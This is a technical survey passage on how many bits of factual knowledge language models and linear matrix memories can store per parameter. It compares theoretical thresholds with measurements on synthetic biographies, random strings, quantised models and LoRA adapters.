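At loads between 1/8 and 1/2, the Hebbian matrix still answers most queries correctly. Barnfield and colleagues use this to prove that a load of 1/2 is achievable. They set aside some of the d coordinates and build a Hebbian matrix on the others. For each fact whose correct score does not lead by enough, they add an outer product in the reserved coordinates, weighted to make up the shortfall. Only a small share of the facts needs this repair, so the repairs hardly interfere with one another.

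This construction is useful as a proof but not as a storage method, because the share of coordinates it reserves, (ln F)^(−1/8), goes to zero very slowly as the number of facts F grows. At 46,500 facts, the share is still 74% (own calculation).

To show that no weight matrix works above a load of 1/2, Barnfield and colleagues look for contradictions among the requirements it must meet. Each fact's correct score must exceed every wrong one, and each of these inequalities is linear in the weights. As a simple case of conflicting inequalities, x > 0, y > 0 and −x − y > 0 cannot all hold, because adding them gives 0 > 0. Above a load of 1/2, the memory's inequalities almost certainly conflict in the same way, because multiplying some of them by positive numbers and adding the results cancels all the weights and leaves 0 > 0.

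The best matrix compensates for the interference on each fact individually. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices of width 150 and plotted the scores. Wrong scores still followed a bell curve, but below capacity the correct scores varied much less than the wrong ones. Their theory predicts that, close to capacity, the correct scores gather just above the highest wrong score, at about √(2 ln F) standard deviations. For 46,500 facts this is 4.6. A Hebbian matrix at its own limit has correct scores of √(8 ln F) standard deviations on average, twice what is needed, so that even the fact with the worst interference has a correct score above its wrong ones (own calculation). The Hebbian matrix therefore gives most facts far more weight than they need, and the excess adds interference.

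Barnfield and colleagues show that if some matrix recalls every fact, minimising the usual training loss with a small enough penalty on large weights will find one. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum.

### Why small memories exceed the threshold

The load of 1/2 is a limit for very large matrices, and smaller ones can hold more. Giorlandino and colleagues trained memories with widths d from 24 to 512 to find the largest number of facts they could recall without error. The measured loads were above 1/2 and fell slowly as the width grew. A straight line fitted to the loads for widths of 180 and more, plotted against 1/ln d, extrapolates to 0.50 ± 0.01 at infinite width.

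The excess arises because the estimate of the highest wrong score, √(2 ln F) standard deviations, is accurate only for enormous F and too high for smaller F. With 46,500 candidates, it gives 4.6, but the highest of that many random scores is typically about 4.2. The correct answer can therefore win with a lower score than the estimate implies. This effect alone would raise the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.62 (own calculation).

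Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more complete correction. The width at which F facts just fit would satisfy

d² = F (2 ln F − 3 ln ln F),

plus terms that are small compared with F ln ln F. They derived this from a simpler model in which all F² combinations of input and answer are independent. In their simulations, the coefficient of ln ln F came out at −2.97, close to the predicted −3. If the formula holds without further terms, the threshold is a load of 0.70 for a million facts and still 0.61 for a trillion (own calculation). For matrices of any practical size, 1/2 is then an underestimate.

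### Conversion to bits per parameter

The load converts directly into bits per parameter. With F possible answers, each fact holds log₂ F bits, or ln F / ln 2. The matrix then stores

F log₂ F / d² = load / ln 2

bits per weight. A load of 1/2 gives 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72, and the Hebbian rule's 1/8 gives 0.18. This conversion and the other calculations under this heading come from no source.

It slightly overstates the content, which is exactly log₂ F! bits when every answer occurs only once. For a width of 1,000 and a load of 1/2, the steps are:

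- F ln F must equal 1,000² / 2 = 500,000, which gives F of about 46,520.
- If the answers were independent, the facts would hold 500,000 / ln 2, or about 721,000 bits.
- Stirling's formula gives ln F! = F ln F − F + ½ ln(2πF) = 500,000 − 46,520 + 6, or about 453,490.
- Dividing by ln 2 gives about 654,000 bits, or 0.65 per weight.

The correction is about 1/ln F of the total, or 9% in this example, and shrinks slowly toward zero as the memory grows. For the Hebbian rule at the same width, it lowers the value from 0.18 to 0.16.

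Finite size has a larger effect in the other direction. The table compares the plain threshold with the conjectured correction, using log₂ F! throughout. The last two columns are rough because they leave out the conjecture's unknown smaller terms.

| Width | Facts at load 1/2 | Bits per weight | Facts with correction | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 755 | 0.61 | 1,200 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 46,500 | 0.65 | 66,700 | 0.97 |
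| 10,000 | 3.3 million | 0.67 | 4.5 million | 0.92 |

Both columns of bits approach 0.72, one from below and the other from above. If the conjecture is right, a realistic figure for the best matrix of width 1,000 is therefore closer to one bit per weight than to 0.72.

Barnfield and colleagues find a similar constant for partial recall, a weaker goal in which the correct answer only has to rank near the top. It is enough for its score to exceed the average score of the strongest competitors, for instance the top 1%. The logarithm then drops out, and the number of facts is a fixed multiple of d². By their formula, a large matrix can rank the correct answer in the top 1% of candidates for 0.123 d² facts, or in the top 10% for 0.246 d² facts, and the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as d grows. For a width of 1,000, that is about 123,000 and 246,000 facts.

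Narrowing the candidates to 1% gives log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits per fact, and narrowing them to 10% gives 3.3 bits. Capacity is 0.82 bits per weight in both cases, and it returns to 0.72 as the shortlist shrinks towards a single answer. Counting shortlists as partial knowledge therefore raises the capacity in bits only slightly, although it involves several times as many facts.

### Matrices of limited rank

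Giorlandino and colleagues also calculated how much capacity a matrix loses when its rank is a fixed share of its width. Any matrix is a sum of outer products between perpendicular directions, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. Limiting the rank to m leaves only m of these terms.

For a large random matrix, the singular values follow a known curve, the quarter-circle law. Let E be the share of the total squared strength in the m largest. Giorlandino and colleagues keep those m terms of the Hebbian matrix and then repair weak facts as before. Dropping the other terms lowers the average correct score from 1 to E and the typical wrong score by a factor of √E. The highest wrong score becomes √(2 × load × E), so recall works as long as

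E > √(2 × load × E), or load < E/2.

The half of the terms with the largest singular values contains 89% of the squared strength. The formula therefore gives a capacity of 0.447 at half rank (own calculation), although the paper reports 0.46. At quarter rank, it gives 0.31.

The proof that no matrix can do better covers every rank in the decoupled version, but only full rank in the original problem. Below full rank in the original problem, a load of E/2 is achievable, but higher loads of up to 1/2 have not been ruled out. In simulations at half and quarter rank, the two versions again had indistinguishable capacities. Limiting the rank makes training non-convex, so it might miss the best solution, but the experiments agreed well with the theory.

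A model stores a low-rank matrix as its two factors, which together have 2md parameters. The third column of the table divides by this number (own calculation, for very large widths). Some of these parameters are redundant, since multiplying one factor by any invertible m × m matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. The last column subtracts these m² redundant parameters from the count.

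| Rank as a share of width | Load at capacity | Bits per parameter | Bits per independent parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1/2 | 0.447 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 1/4 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 1/10 | 0.157 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 1/100 | 0.019 | 1.37 | 1.38 |

As the rank shrinks relative to the width, both columns rise towards 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. Every term uses the same number of parameters, but the terms with the largest singular values add the most capacity. The largest squared singular values are four times the average.

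Part of this gain comes from longer embeddings, which do not count as parameters. A million parameters can form either a full matrix of width 1,000 or two quarter-rank factors of width 1,414. At the large-width threshold, the factors hold about 56,900 facts, compared with 46,500 for the full matrix, but they require an embedding of 1,414 numbers per item instead of 1,000 (own calculation).

No comparable constant is known for two-layer memories with a nonlinear function. Nichani and colleagues' theorem does not specify one, and Giorlandino and colleagues propose studying nonlinear two-layer models in future work.

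### Two labels per weight in a perceptron

An older result for the perceptron gives exactly two bits per weight, the figure Allen-Zhu and Li found in language models. A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds the products, and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" otherwise. Barnfield and colleagues trace the calculation of its capacity to Thomas Cover in 1965, and Elizabeth Gardner later studied the problem with methods from statistical physics.

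The constant follows from a count (own calculation, retracing the classical argument). Let C(P, N) be the number of ways in which N weights can label P random inputs. If one adds another input, an existing labelling splits into two when some choice of weights that produces it gives the new input a sum of exactly zero. Such weights have only N − 1 free dimensions, so

C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1).

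This is the rule behind Pascal's triangle. The probability that a perceptron with N weights can produce a random set of P labels therefore equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is exactly one half when P = 2N. With 1,000 weights, it is 99% for 1,900 labels and 1.5% for 2,100. A large perceptron can thus store two yes-or-no labels, or two bits, per weight.

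The agreement between the perceptron's capacity and the measured two bits does not show that language models store facts the way a perceptron stores labels. The perceptron's capacity is for a task with two possible answers, and a matrix memory stores far less per parameter on that task. With two answers, only the difference between their scores matters, and a perceptron with d weights can compute that difference. The matrix can therefore store only 2d facts in its d² parameters, or 0.002 bits per parameter at a width of 1,000 (own calculation). When every fact has its own answer, the same matrix can store about 0.7 bits per parameter.

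The parameter counts also differ. Allen-Zhu and Li divide by a total that includes the embeddings and the weights that process a question's wording, whereas the perceptron's count excludes any parameters needed to produce its inputs. Among the exact results for linear memories, the threshold for matrices with many answers is closer to factual recall, and its constant is 0.72.

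## How the two-bits-per-parameter figure was measured

Allen-Zhu and Li generated random facts about fictional people, which let them count the knowledge in bits. They trained language models on biographies stating these facts and calculated from the models' predictions how many bits the weights must contain. The best models held slightly more than two bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3.

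### Fictional people and their biographies

Each fictional person has a name picked at random from 160 million possibilities and six attributes picked from fixed lists. The picks are uniform and independent, so knowing one attribute doesn't help predict another.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
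| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| All six together | about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations | 47.59 |

Names also count as knowledge, because a model has to learn which of the 160 million possible names occur in the data. For N people, this adds about log₂(160 million / N) bits per person, or 7.3 bits for a million people and 14 bits for ten thousand (own calculation).

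In the main dataset, bioS, each biography consists of six English sentences, such as "She completed her education with a focus on Communications." A program builds each sentence from one of 50 templates and shuffles the order, so each person has about 11 trillion possible biographies. The program writes a new one for every exposure, so a model hardly ever sees the same text twice.

Allen-Zhu and Li also built three variants to test whether the wording or the kind of fact affects the result. In the simplest one, each person has a single biography that never changes. In a more realistic one, Meta's language model Llama 2 wrote 40 biographies of each person. The last variant, bioD, replaces birthdays and employers with artificial attributes such as "ID 7", and researchers can freely set the attributes' number, length and range of values.

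The models use the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with a newer way of encoding word positions. They start from random weights and learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In the main experiments, each fact appears 1,000 times during training. For a million people, this comes to about 86 billion tokens of training text (own calculation from the number of training steps).

### Why average loss does not measure knowledge

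Researchers usually measure a language model by its average loss per token. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls.

This average reflects both the facts and the wording around them. In bioS, the choice of templates and their order adds log₂(50⁶ × 6!), or 43 bits, per biography, nearly as much as the attributes themselves (own calculation). The program chooses the wording at random each time, so no model can predict it and there is nothing to store. A model that had stored every fact would still have a considerable average loss. Longer stock phrases would lower the average without the model storing any more facts.

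Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add up the losses on only the tokens that state a name or a value, instead of averaging them. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole answer, so the losses add up to the negative logarithm of that probability. The total is the same whether the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, treats a year as one token or as four.

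The knowledge credited to a model is the number of bits in a fact minus the model's loss on it. A birth date holds 16.04 bits. A model that has learnt only the list of possible dates gives the right one a probability of 1/67,200, so its loss is 16.04 bits and it gets credit for zero. A model that gives the right date a probability of one half has a loss of one bit and gets credit for 15.04. A model that knows the day and the year but has to guess the month has a loss of log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, and gets credit for 12.45 (own calculation).

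### From losses to a lower bound on the weights

The subtraction measures how well a model predicts the facts. To show that the weights must hold the information, Allen-Zhu and Li prove a lower bound on the number of different settings the weights can take. Their proof, shortened below, generalises the counting argument for perfect recall.

Suppose the random process could have produced S equally likely datasets, and the weights have W possible settings. Training picks one setting after seeing the data. Any single setting spreads its predictions over all S datasets, and the probabilities that it gives them add up to at most 1. All W settings together therefore have at most W units of probability to spread over S datasets. Even if training always picks the best setting, the true dataset gets a probability of at most W/S on average. This means that

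W ≥ S × (average probability of the true dataset),

and taking logarithms gives

log₂ W ≥ log₂ S − (average total loss in bits).

The second line also uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. With perfect recall, the loss is zero and the inequality becomes the earlier bound W ≥ S.

The full theorem also covers names. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so the best it can do is give each of the N names a probability of 1/N. Its loss on a name is then log₂ N bits, compared with log₂(160 million) bits for a model that assigns every possible name the same probability. The difference is the 7.3 bits per person in the example above.

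For bioD, the theorem has a third term for learning which strings can occur as values. Allen-Zhu and Li omit this term for bioS, so they treat the lists of possible values, such as the 300 universities, as given. These lists contain only a few hundred entries, so the omission hardly matters in a dataset with a million people.

### The capacity ratio, with a worked example

In terms of these losses, the capacity ratio is

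R = [ N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂) ] / P.

- N is the number of people in the data.
- N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million.
- S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, about 2.1 × 10¹⁴.
- p₁ is the loss on a name, averaged over people.
- p₂ is the summed loss on one person's six attributes, averaged over people.
- P is the number of parameters.

Both losses use natural logarithms, so they are measured in nats and the formula contains powers of e. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

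Suppose a model with 25 million parameters has learnt from a million biographies and ends with p₁ = 14 and p₂ = 3 (own calculation). It gets credit for 27.25 − 14 × 1.44 = 7.1 bits per name and 47.6 − 3 × 1.44 = 43.3 bits per set of attributes. The total is 50.3 bits per person, or 50.3 million bits for all the biographies. Dividing by 25 million parameters gives R = 2.01.

A perfect model would have p₁ = ln N and p₂ = 0, which leads to the maximum ratio that the dataset allows:

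R_max = [ N log₂(N₀ / N) + N log₂ S₀ ] / P.

R_max is the number of bits in the data divided by the number of parameters in the model. For a million people, the names contain 7.3 million bits and the attributes 47.6 million, about 55 million in total. In the experiments, recall was near-perfect when R_max was at most 1.8, so a model with about 30 million parameters (55 million / 1.8) should be large enough. At the highest ratio in any run, 2.3, a model with fewer than 24 million parameters could not store everything (own calculation).

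### Results at 1,000 exposures

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models with between one million and half a billion parameters on datasets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. A large model trained on a small dataset has a low ratio of learned bits to parameters because the dataset contains too few facts. The data on 10,000 people contains about 0.6 million bits, so a model with 100 million parameters can store at most 0.006 bits per parameter from it (own calculation). The informative number is therefore the peak ratio, the highest that any model reaches.

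The peak was consistently at least 2 bits per parameter. It did not depend on whether the models were deep and narrow or shallow and wide, although single-layer models did slightly worse. All models with an R_max of up to 1.8 had near-perfect recall, which is evidence that the peak did not come from one lucky model. Models with a higher R_max levelled off, and none exceeded 2.3 bits per parameter.

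The upper limit of 2.3 bits per parameter has less support in large models than the lower one. For datasets of two million people or more, Allen-Zhu and Li saved computing time by concentrating on one model size per dataset, chosen so that R_max was about 2. From the layer dimensions, R_max comes to 2.07 for two million people, 2.15 for five million and 2.02 for ten million (own calculation). These runs confirm that models with 50 to 250 million parameters can store about two bits per parameter, but none had enough data to reach 2.3. On the smaller datasets, only models with fewer than 24 million parameters could have exceeded 2.3, so the experiments tested the upper limit only in these quite small models.

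The bioD experiments varied the facts themselves:

| Property of the data | Range |
|---|---|
| Attributes per person | 1 to 50 |
| Parts per value (a date has three: month, day, year) | 1 to 50 |
| Length of each part in tokens | 1 to 50 |
| Options for each part | 10 to 10,000 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 20 to 40,000 |

The peak ratio was at least 2 throughout. It stayed stable as the number of options changed, whereas a single matrix with fixed random embeddings stores far fewer bits per weight when there are few possible answers. However, attribute values do not always provide most of the bits. One attribute with ten options holds 3.3 bits, less than the 7.3 bits in a name when there are a million people (own calculation).

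Changing the wording made little difference either. The peak was slightly below 2 bits per parameter both with one fixed biography per person and with the biographies written by Llama 2. Allen-Zhu and Li say the models wasted some capacity on sentence structures in the fixed biographies and on irrelevant details that Llama 2 added to the others. Storing 40 versions of the same facts therefore doesn't require a model 40 times as large.

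When each biography's wording is fixed, a model can also store the 43 bits per person in the choice and order of templates. A model that split a total capacity of two bits per parameter evenly between wording and facts would have a ratio of little more than 1 for the facts (own calculation). The measured ratio fell only slightly, so the models either learnt little of the wording or stored it in addition to two bits per parameter of facts. The capacity ratio can't distinguish between these possibilities because it covers only names and values.

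### Answering questions about the facts

A model might complete "Anya Briar Forger was born on" and still fail when asked for her birthday. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found this in models trained on only one fixed biography per person, which could reproduce the text but answered almost no questions about it correctly.

To test the two-bit models, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each one on questions such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", with their answers, for half of the people in a dataset. They then asked about the other half. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about these people, so a correct answer had to come from the original training. Fine-tuning changed the model only through small low-rank additions to the weights. They tried nine sizes for these additions and report the best result.

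The models were nearly as accurate on the unseen half as they were at completing the original biographies. Only models at the limit of their capacity did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2. The comparison counts correct answers rather than bits, so it does not give a separate capacity ratio for usable knowledge. It does show that models can use most of the two bits per parameter to answer questions, provided that the training text states each fact in many different ways.

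### Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits

The models had 16-bit weights, so two bits per parameter could have meant that most of the bits in each weight were unnecessary. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by quantising the models, which means rounding their weights to fewer bits. They used GPTQ, which rounds a trained model's weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors.

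Rounding the weights to int8 had a negligible effect, even in models at their peak ratio. Rounding them to int4 reduced the ratio to about 0.7 bits per parameter. The counting argument alone does not explain this loss, since a 4-bit weight has room for two bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that models with int4 weights need special training techniques.

In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tried this on the same kind of biographies with quantisation-aware training. In this method, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights throughout training, while the optimiser adjusts more precise copies of them. The table shows capacity ratios for a 27-million-parameter model. "Ternary" weights can take only three values.

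| Weights | GPTQ after training | Rounding during training, gradual slowdown | Rounding during training, late slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no rounding | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| int8 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| int4 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| int3 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The last two columns show different schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The gradual slowdown lowers it over the whole run, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and the late slowdown lowers it only in the final tenth.

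The int8 results agree with those of Allen-Zhu and Li. For int4, training with rounded weights preserves far more knowledge than rounding after training, but the best ratio is still about a quarter below that of the 16-bit models. GPTQ loses much more knowledge here than in the original experiments, leaving a ratio of 0.14 compared with 0.7, so the loss evidently depends on details of the method and the models. The table's labels are approximate because all models trained with rounding had 4-bit embeddings and output layers.

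The low values for ternary weights under a gradual slowdown show a weakness of the capacity ratio. Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured the ratio during training and found that it rose to a respectable level and then collapsed because of a single attribute, the birth month, which these models had never learnt. The output weights for the twelve months kept growing until the models were extremely confident in wrong months. Their predictions of the other attributes barely changed.

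The ratio still fell, because a single item can add an unlimited loss to the sum. If a model gives the correct month a probability of e⁻³⁰, the loss is 30 nats, or 43 bits, which cancels nearly everything the model knows about that person (own calculation). When Paudel and Sheshappanavar removed the month from the biographies or made it predictable from the first name, the collapse disappeared. A compression-based estimate showed no drop in the collapsed models, and the paper leaves open how much knowledge those models lost. Allen-Zhu and Li's formula therefore gives a lower bound on what the weights contain, and this bound can be far below the true amount when a model is confidently wrong.

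### Independent replications

At least two other groups have repeated the basic measurement, both with small models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 40 million parameters on 20,000 to 500,000 fictional people. They described each person with five attributes instead of six and trained on each person 1,000 times. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter.

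They did the same with looped models, which pass the text through the same layers four times. A looped model performs several times as much computation as an ordinary one with the same number of parameters, but it also stored about 2 bits per parameter. The capacity to store facts therefore depended on the number of parameters and not on computation per token.

The 16-bit models of Paudel and Sheshappanavar stored fewer bits per parameter. Six runs with 27 million parameters averaged 1.72, and two runs with 47 million averaged 1.62. A third run at the larger size failed during training. The datasets contained 2.25 bits per parameter, enough for a model to reach 2.

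Several differences may have contributed to the gap. These models have separate embeddings for input and output, which adds parameters, while GPT-2 uses one set for both. The averages of 1.72 and 1.62 come from a single dataset size for each model, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li report the peak over many combinations of models and datasets. The 16-bit models had also not learned the birth month and could only guess it. For the smaller model, this accounts for about 0.15 bits per parameter (own calculation), roughly half of the gap.

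The replications support a value between about 1.6 and 2 bits per parameter for small transformers after long training on random facts. The value is specific to this kind of knowledge. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?*, using random sequences of tokens instead of biographies.

### Conditions behind the figure

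The original paper appeared as an extended abstract at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the full version went through the conference's review. The two-bits-per-parameter figure depends on several choices.

GPT-2 has an embedding for each of about 50,000 tokens, but the bioS biographies use only 3,275 of them. Allen-Zhu and Li leave the unused embeddings out of the parameter count, so the smallest standard GPT-2 model counts as 88 million parameters instead of 124 million. This is reasonable, because an embedding for a token that never occurs can't store anything about the people. But it makes a large difference for small models. A model with two layers and a width of 128 has about 0.8 million parameters by this count and 6.8 million with the full vocabulary, which would turn 2 bits per parameter into 0.24 (own calculation). This matters when comparing the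 figure with a model's advertised size.

The facts are also unusually easy to measure because they are random, independent and equally common, and the model sees each one 1,000 times in training. With that many exposures, other common transformer designs also come close to two bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, the peak is only about one bit per parameter, and it can fall much further when most of the training text is useless.

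Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate from models of at most half a billion parameters to one with 7 billion. At two bits per parameter, such a model could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They did not train a model of this size on the biographies, partly because a single run with ten million people already took 64 high-end processors eight and a half days, and they saw no need to go further. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) offers some support for generalising from small models to large ones. It cites earlier findings that small models trained on such biographies store and use knowledge much as large language models do. However, a similar mechanism does not guarantee the same number of bits per parameter.

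The comparison with Wikipedia also depends on an estimate of how much knowledge real text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at no more than 16 billion. All of this fits into 14 billion bits only if the text contains less than 0.7 bits of new knowledge per word. Their sample biography has 54 words and, in a dataset of a million people, contains about 55 bits, or about one bit per word. At that density, the 20.5 billion words would contain about 21 billion bits and require a model with more than 10 billion parameters (own calculation). The lower density is plausible because encyclopedias and textbooks contain far more repetition, both within and across texts, than random biographies do, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure it.

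## Whether the toy constant and the measured constants agree

Measurements on data other than biographies range from about 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter, so the two bits measured on biographies is not a universal capacity of transformers. The toy model, the best linear matrix, stores 0.72 bits per weight, near the bottom of that range. Two of the measurements are close to 0.72, but probably by coincidence, since similar models store about 3.5 bits per parameter under other conditions. The constant for biographies is about 2.8 times that of the matrix, and known effects explain only part of the difference.

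### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704. They measured how much a model had memorized of a string as 704 bits minus the model's loss on it. No string helps to predict another, so any loss below 704 bits must come from stored information. For each model, they enlarged the dataset until the total memorized across all strings stopped growing, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

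The models had one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and were trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step. About 36,000 strings are enough to fill a model with 6.9 million parameters. With that many strings, each one appears about 58,000 times during training (own calculation), whereas Allen-Zhu and Li used 1,000 exposures.

With 16-bit weights, models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter across 16 combinations of width and depth, and individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. With 32-bit weights, the average rose to 3.83, an increase of only 9% for twice as many bits per weight.

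The ratio also depends little on the vocabulary size or length of the strings. It was about 3.5 to 3.6 for vocabularies of 128 to 2,048 tokens, and 3.4 to 3.5 for strings of 64 to 256 tokens (own calculation from the measured totals).

### Random labels and binary strings

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much lower constant. Their models read four random tokens and learn a random label with 115 possible values, or 6.8 bits. The models are two-layer transformers with widths of 10 to 22 and about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters (own calculation from the paper's formula). Song and Ye trained each model on eight dataset sizes and again took the highest total as its capacity. A straight line fitted to capacity against parameter count has a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter and an intercept of 625 bits. A line forced through zero has a slope of 0.830.

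Song and Ye wanted a constant for the training settings in their study of grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. The settings include two that discourage memorisation, strong weight decay (which shrinks all weights at every step) and dropout (which randomly switches off some hidden units).

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits, whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with a = 1. They counted a string as 100 stored bits once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. By this measure, models with one layer stored about 0.5 bits per parameter and models with 12 layers stored about 1.

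This count is coarse. There are about 2⁴⁴ ways to place ten errors among 100 digits, so a string recalled with ten errors may account for only 56 stored bits. A string recalled with 85% accuracy, however, adds nothing to the count. The strings also differ enormously in frequency, with the most common appearing about four million times in the 12-layer runs and the rarest about 42 times (own calculation).

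### LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter adds a low-rank matrix to some of a finished model's weight matrices. Training changes only the two factors of each added matrix and leaves the original weights frozen. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained such adapters on a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters. They used the same kind of random strings as Morris and colleagues, and divided the stored bits by the number of adapter parameters.

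The table gives their results after 16,000 and 256,000 steps of 512 strings each. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately.

| Trained part | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
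| Rank 5, MLP layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all layers | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Rank 8, attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| Rank 1, all layers | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| 190 vectors placed before the text | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Four of these options have almost the same number of parameters, but their capacities range from 0.19 to 3.06 bits per parameter, so capacity per parameter depends on where the parameters act.

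The measured capacity also depends on the frozen weights. A rank-16 adapter on a randomly initialised model stored only 0.71 bits per parameter after 64,000 steps. Tan and colleagues traced this to the scale of the model's output scores. A token could score at most about 3.8 while the other 2,047 scored close to zero, which limited its probability to about 2%. The model could therefore save at most half of the 11 bits per token. When they added one trainable number that multiplied all the scores, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

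Rank-1 adapters on two much larger language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per adapter parameter and were still improving when training ended. Adapters on Pythia models stored only 0.7 to 1.3. Before training, the two smaller Pythia models gave random strings far lower probabilities than uniform guessing would, and no bits are counted as stored for a string until the adapter raises its probability above the uniform level.

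### The constants side by side

| Source | Stored items | Basis of the bit count | Parameters | Training | Precision | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies | Loss on names and values | 1 to 500 million | 1,000 exposures | 16-bit | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Loss on all tokens | 0.1 to 20 million | 1,000,000 steps | 16-bit | 3.5–3.6 |
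| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Loss on all tokens | 0.1 to 7 million | 1,000,000 steps | 32-bit | 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | Loss on all tokens | 2.2 million | 256,000 steps | – | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA | Random strings | Loss on all tokens | 12,000 to 197,000 | 256,000 steps | – | 2.0–3.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Binary strings, Zipf frequencies | 100 bits per string at 90% accuracy | Models with 1 or 12 layers | 80,000 or 200,000 steps | – | 0.5 or 1 |
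| Song and Ye | Random labels | Loss on the label | 5,600 to 20,700 | Up to 5,000 exposures | 32-bit | 0.79–0.83 |
| Theory of the best linear matrix | One-to-one pairs | Perfect recall of every pair | d², in the limit of large d | Best possible weights | Real numbers | 0.72 |

### Why the measurements disagree

In the experiments, precision, string length and vocabulary size have only small effects, so they don't explain the gap between biographies and random strings. The number of exposures can't fully explain it either. After 16,000 steps, the fully trained model of Tan and colleagues had seen each string fewer than 400 times (own calculation from dataset sizes) but already stored 3.04 bits per parameter, whereas biography models store two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures.

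The most plausible remaining explanation is the difference in content. A token in a random string carries 11 bits of new information. A biography in a dataset of a million people carries about 55 bits in 86 tokens, or 0.64 bits per token (own calculation). A biography model also has to learn English sentences, recognise a name wherever it appears and produce the right fact under 50 different wordings. These tasks presumably use up parameters, but this is a guess, because none of the experiments trained the same model in the same way on both kinds of data.

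Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the two-bit figure from the losses of unquantised models and tested quantisation separately, so quantisation does not explain the gap. Morris and colleagues incorrectly describe the figure as an estimate based on quantisation.

The reasons for the low value on random labels are also guesses. Weight decay and dropout are obvious candidates, but Song and Ye did not measure capacity without them, and they caution that their margin of error does not cover other optimisers or larger widths. Their models also lacked a working token-position signal because of a programming error they report. Small size alone is a less likely reason. The smallest model of Morris and colleagues, with 80,000 parameters, stored 3.9 bits per parameter, although it had four times as many parameters as Song and Ye's largest model.

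The strict threshold, the rarity of most strings and incomplete training could each lower the constant for the binary strings. Nguyen and colleagues report that the loss was still falling slowly when training ended. They repeated the experiment with equally common strings and found that the loss again depended on the parameter count, but they give no separate capacity for that case.

### Finite size and partial credit

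The 0.72-bit value applies to infinitely large matrices. The finite-size correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture raises it to about 0.97 bits at a width of 1,000. That alone would reduce the gap with the biography figure from a factor of 2.8 to about 2.1.

The correction changes too slowly to show up in the language-model data. Between widths of 100 and 10,000, capacity per weight falls by only 13%, although the number of weights grows ten-thousandfold. Measurements on transformers vary by more than that for other reasons.

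Partial credit is a second possible explanation. The threshold for the matrix requires every correct answer to score highest, whereas most of the measurements count any reduction in loss. This makes a large difference for a matrix built with the Hebbian rule (own calculation below, treating the scores as independent).

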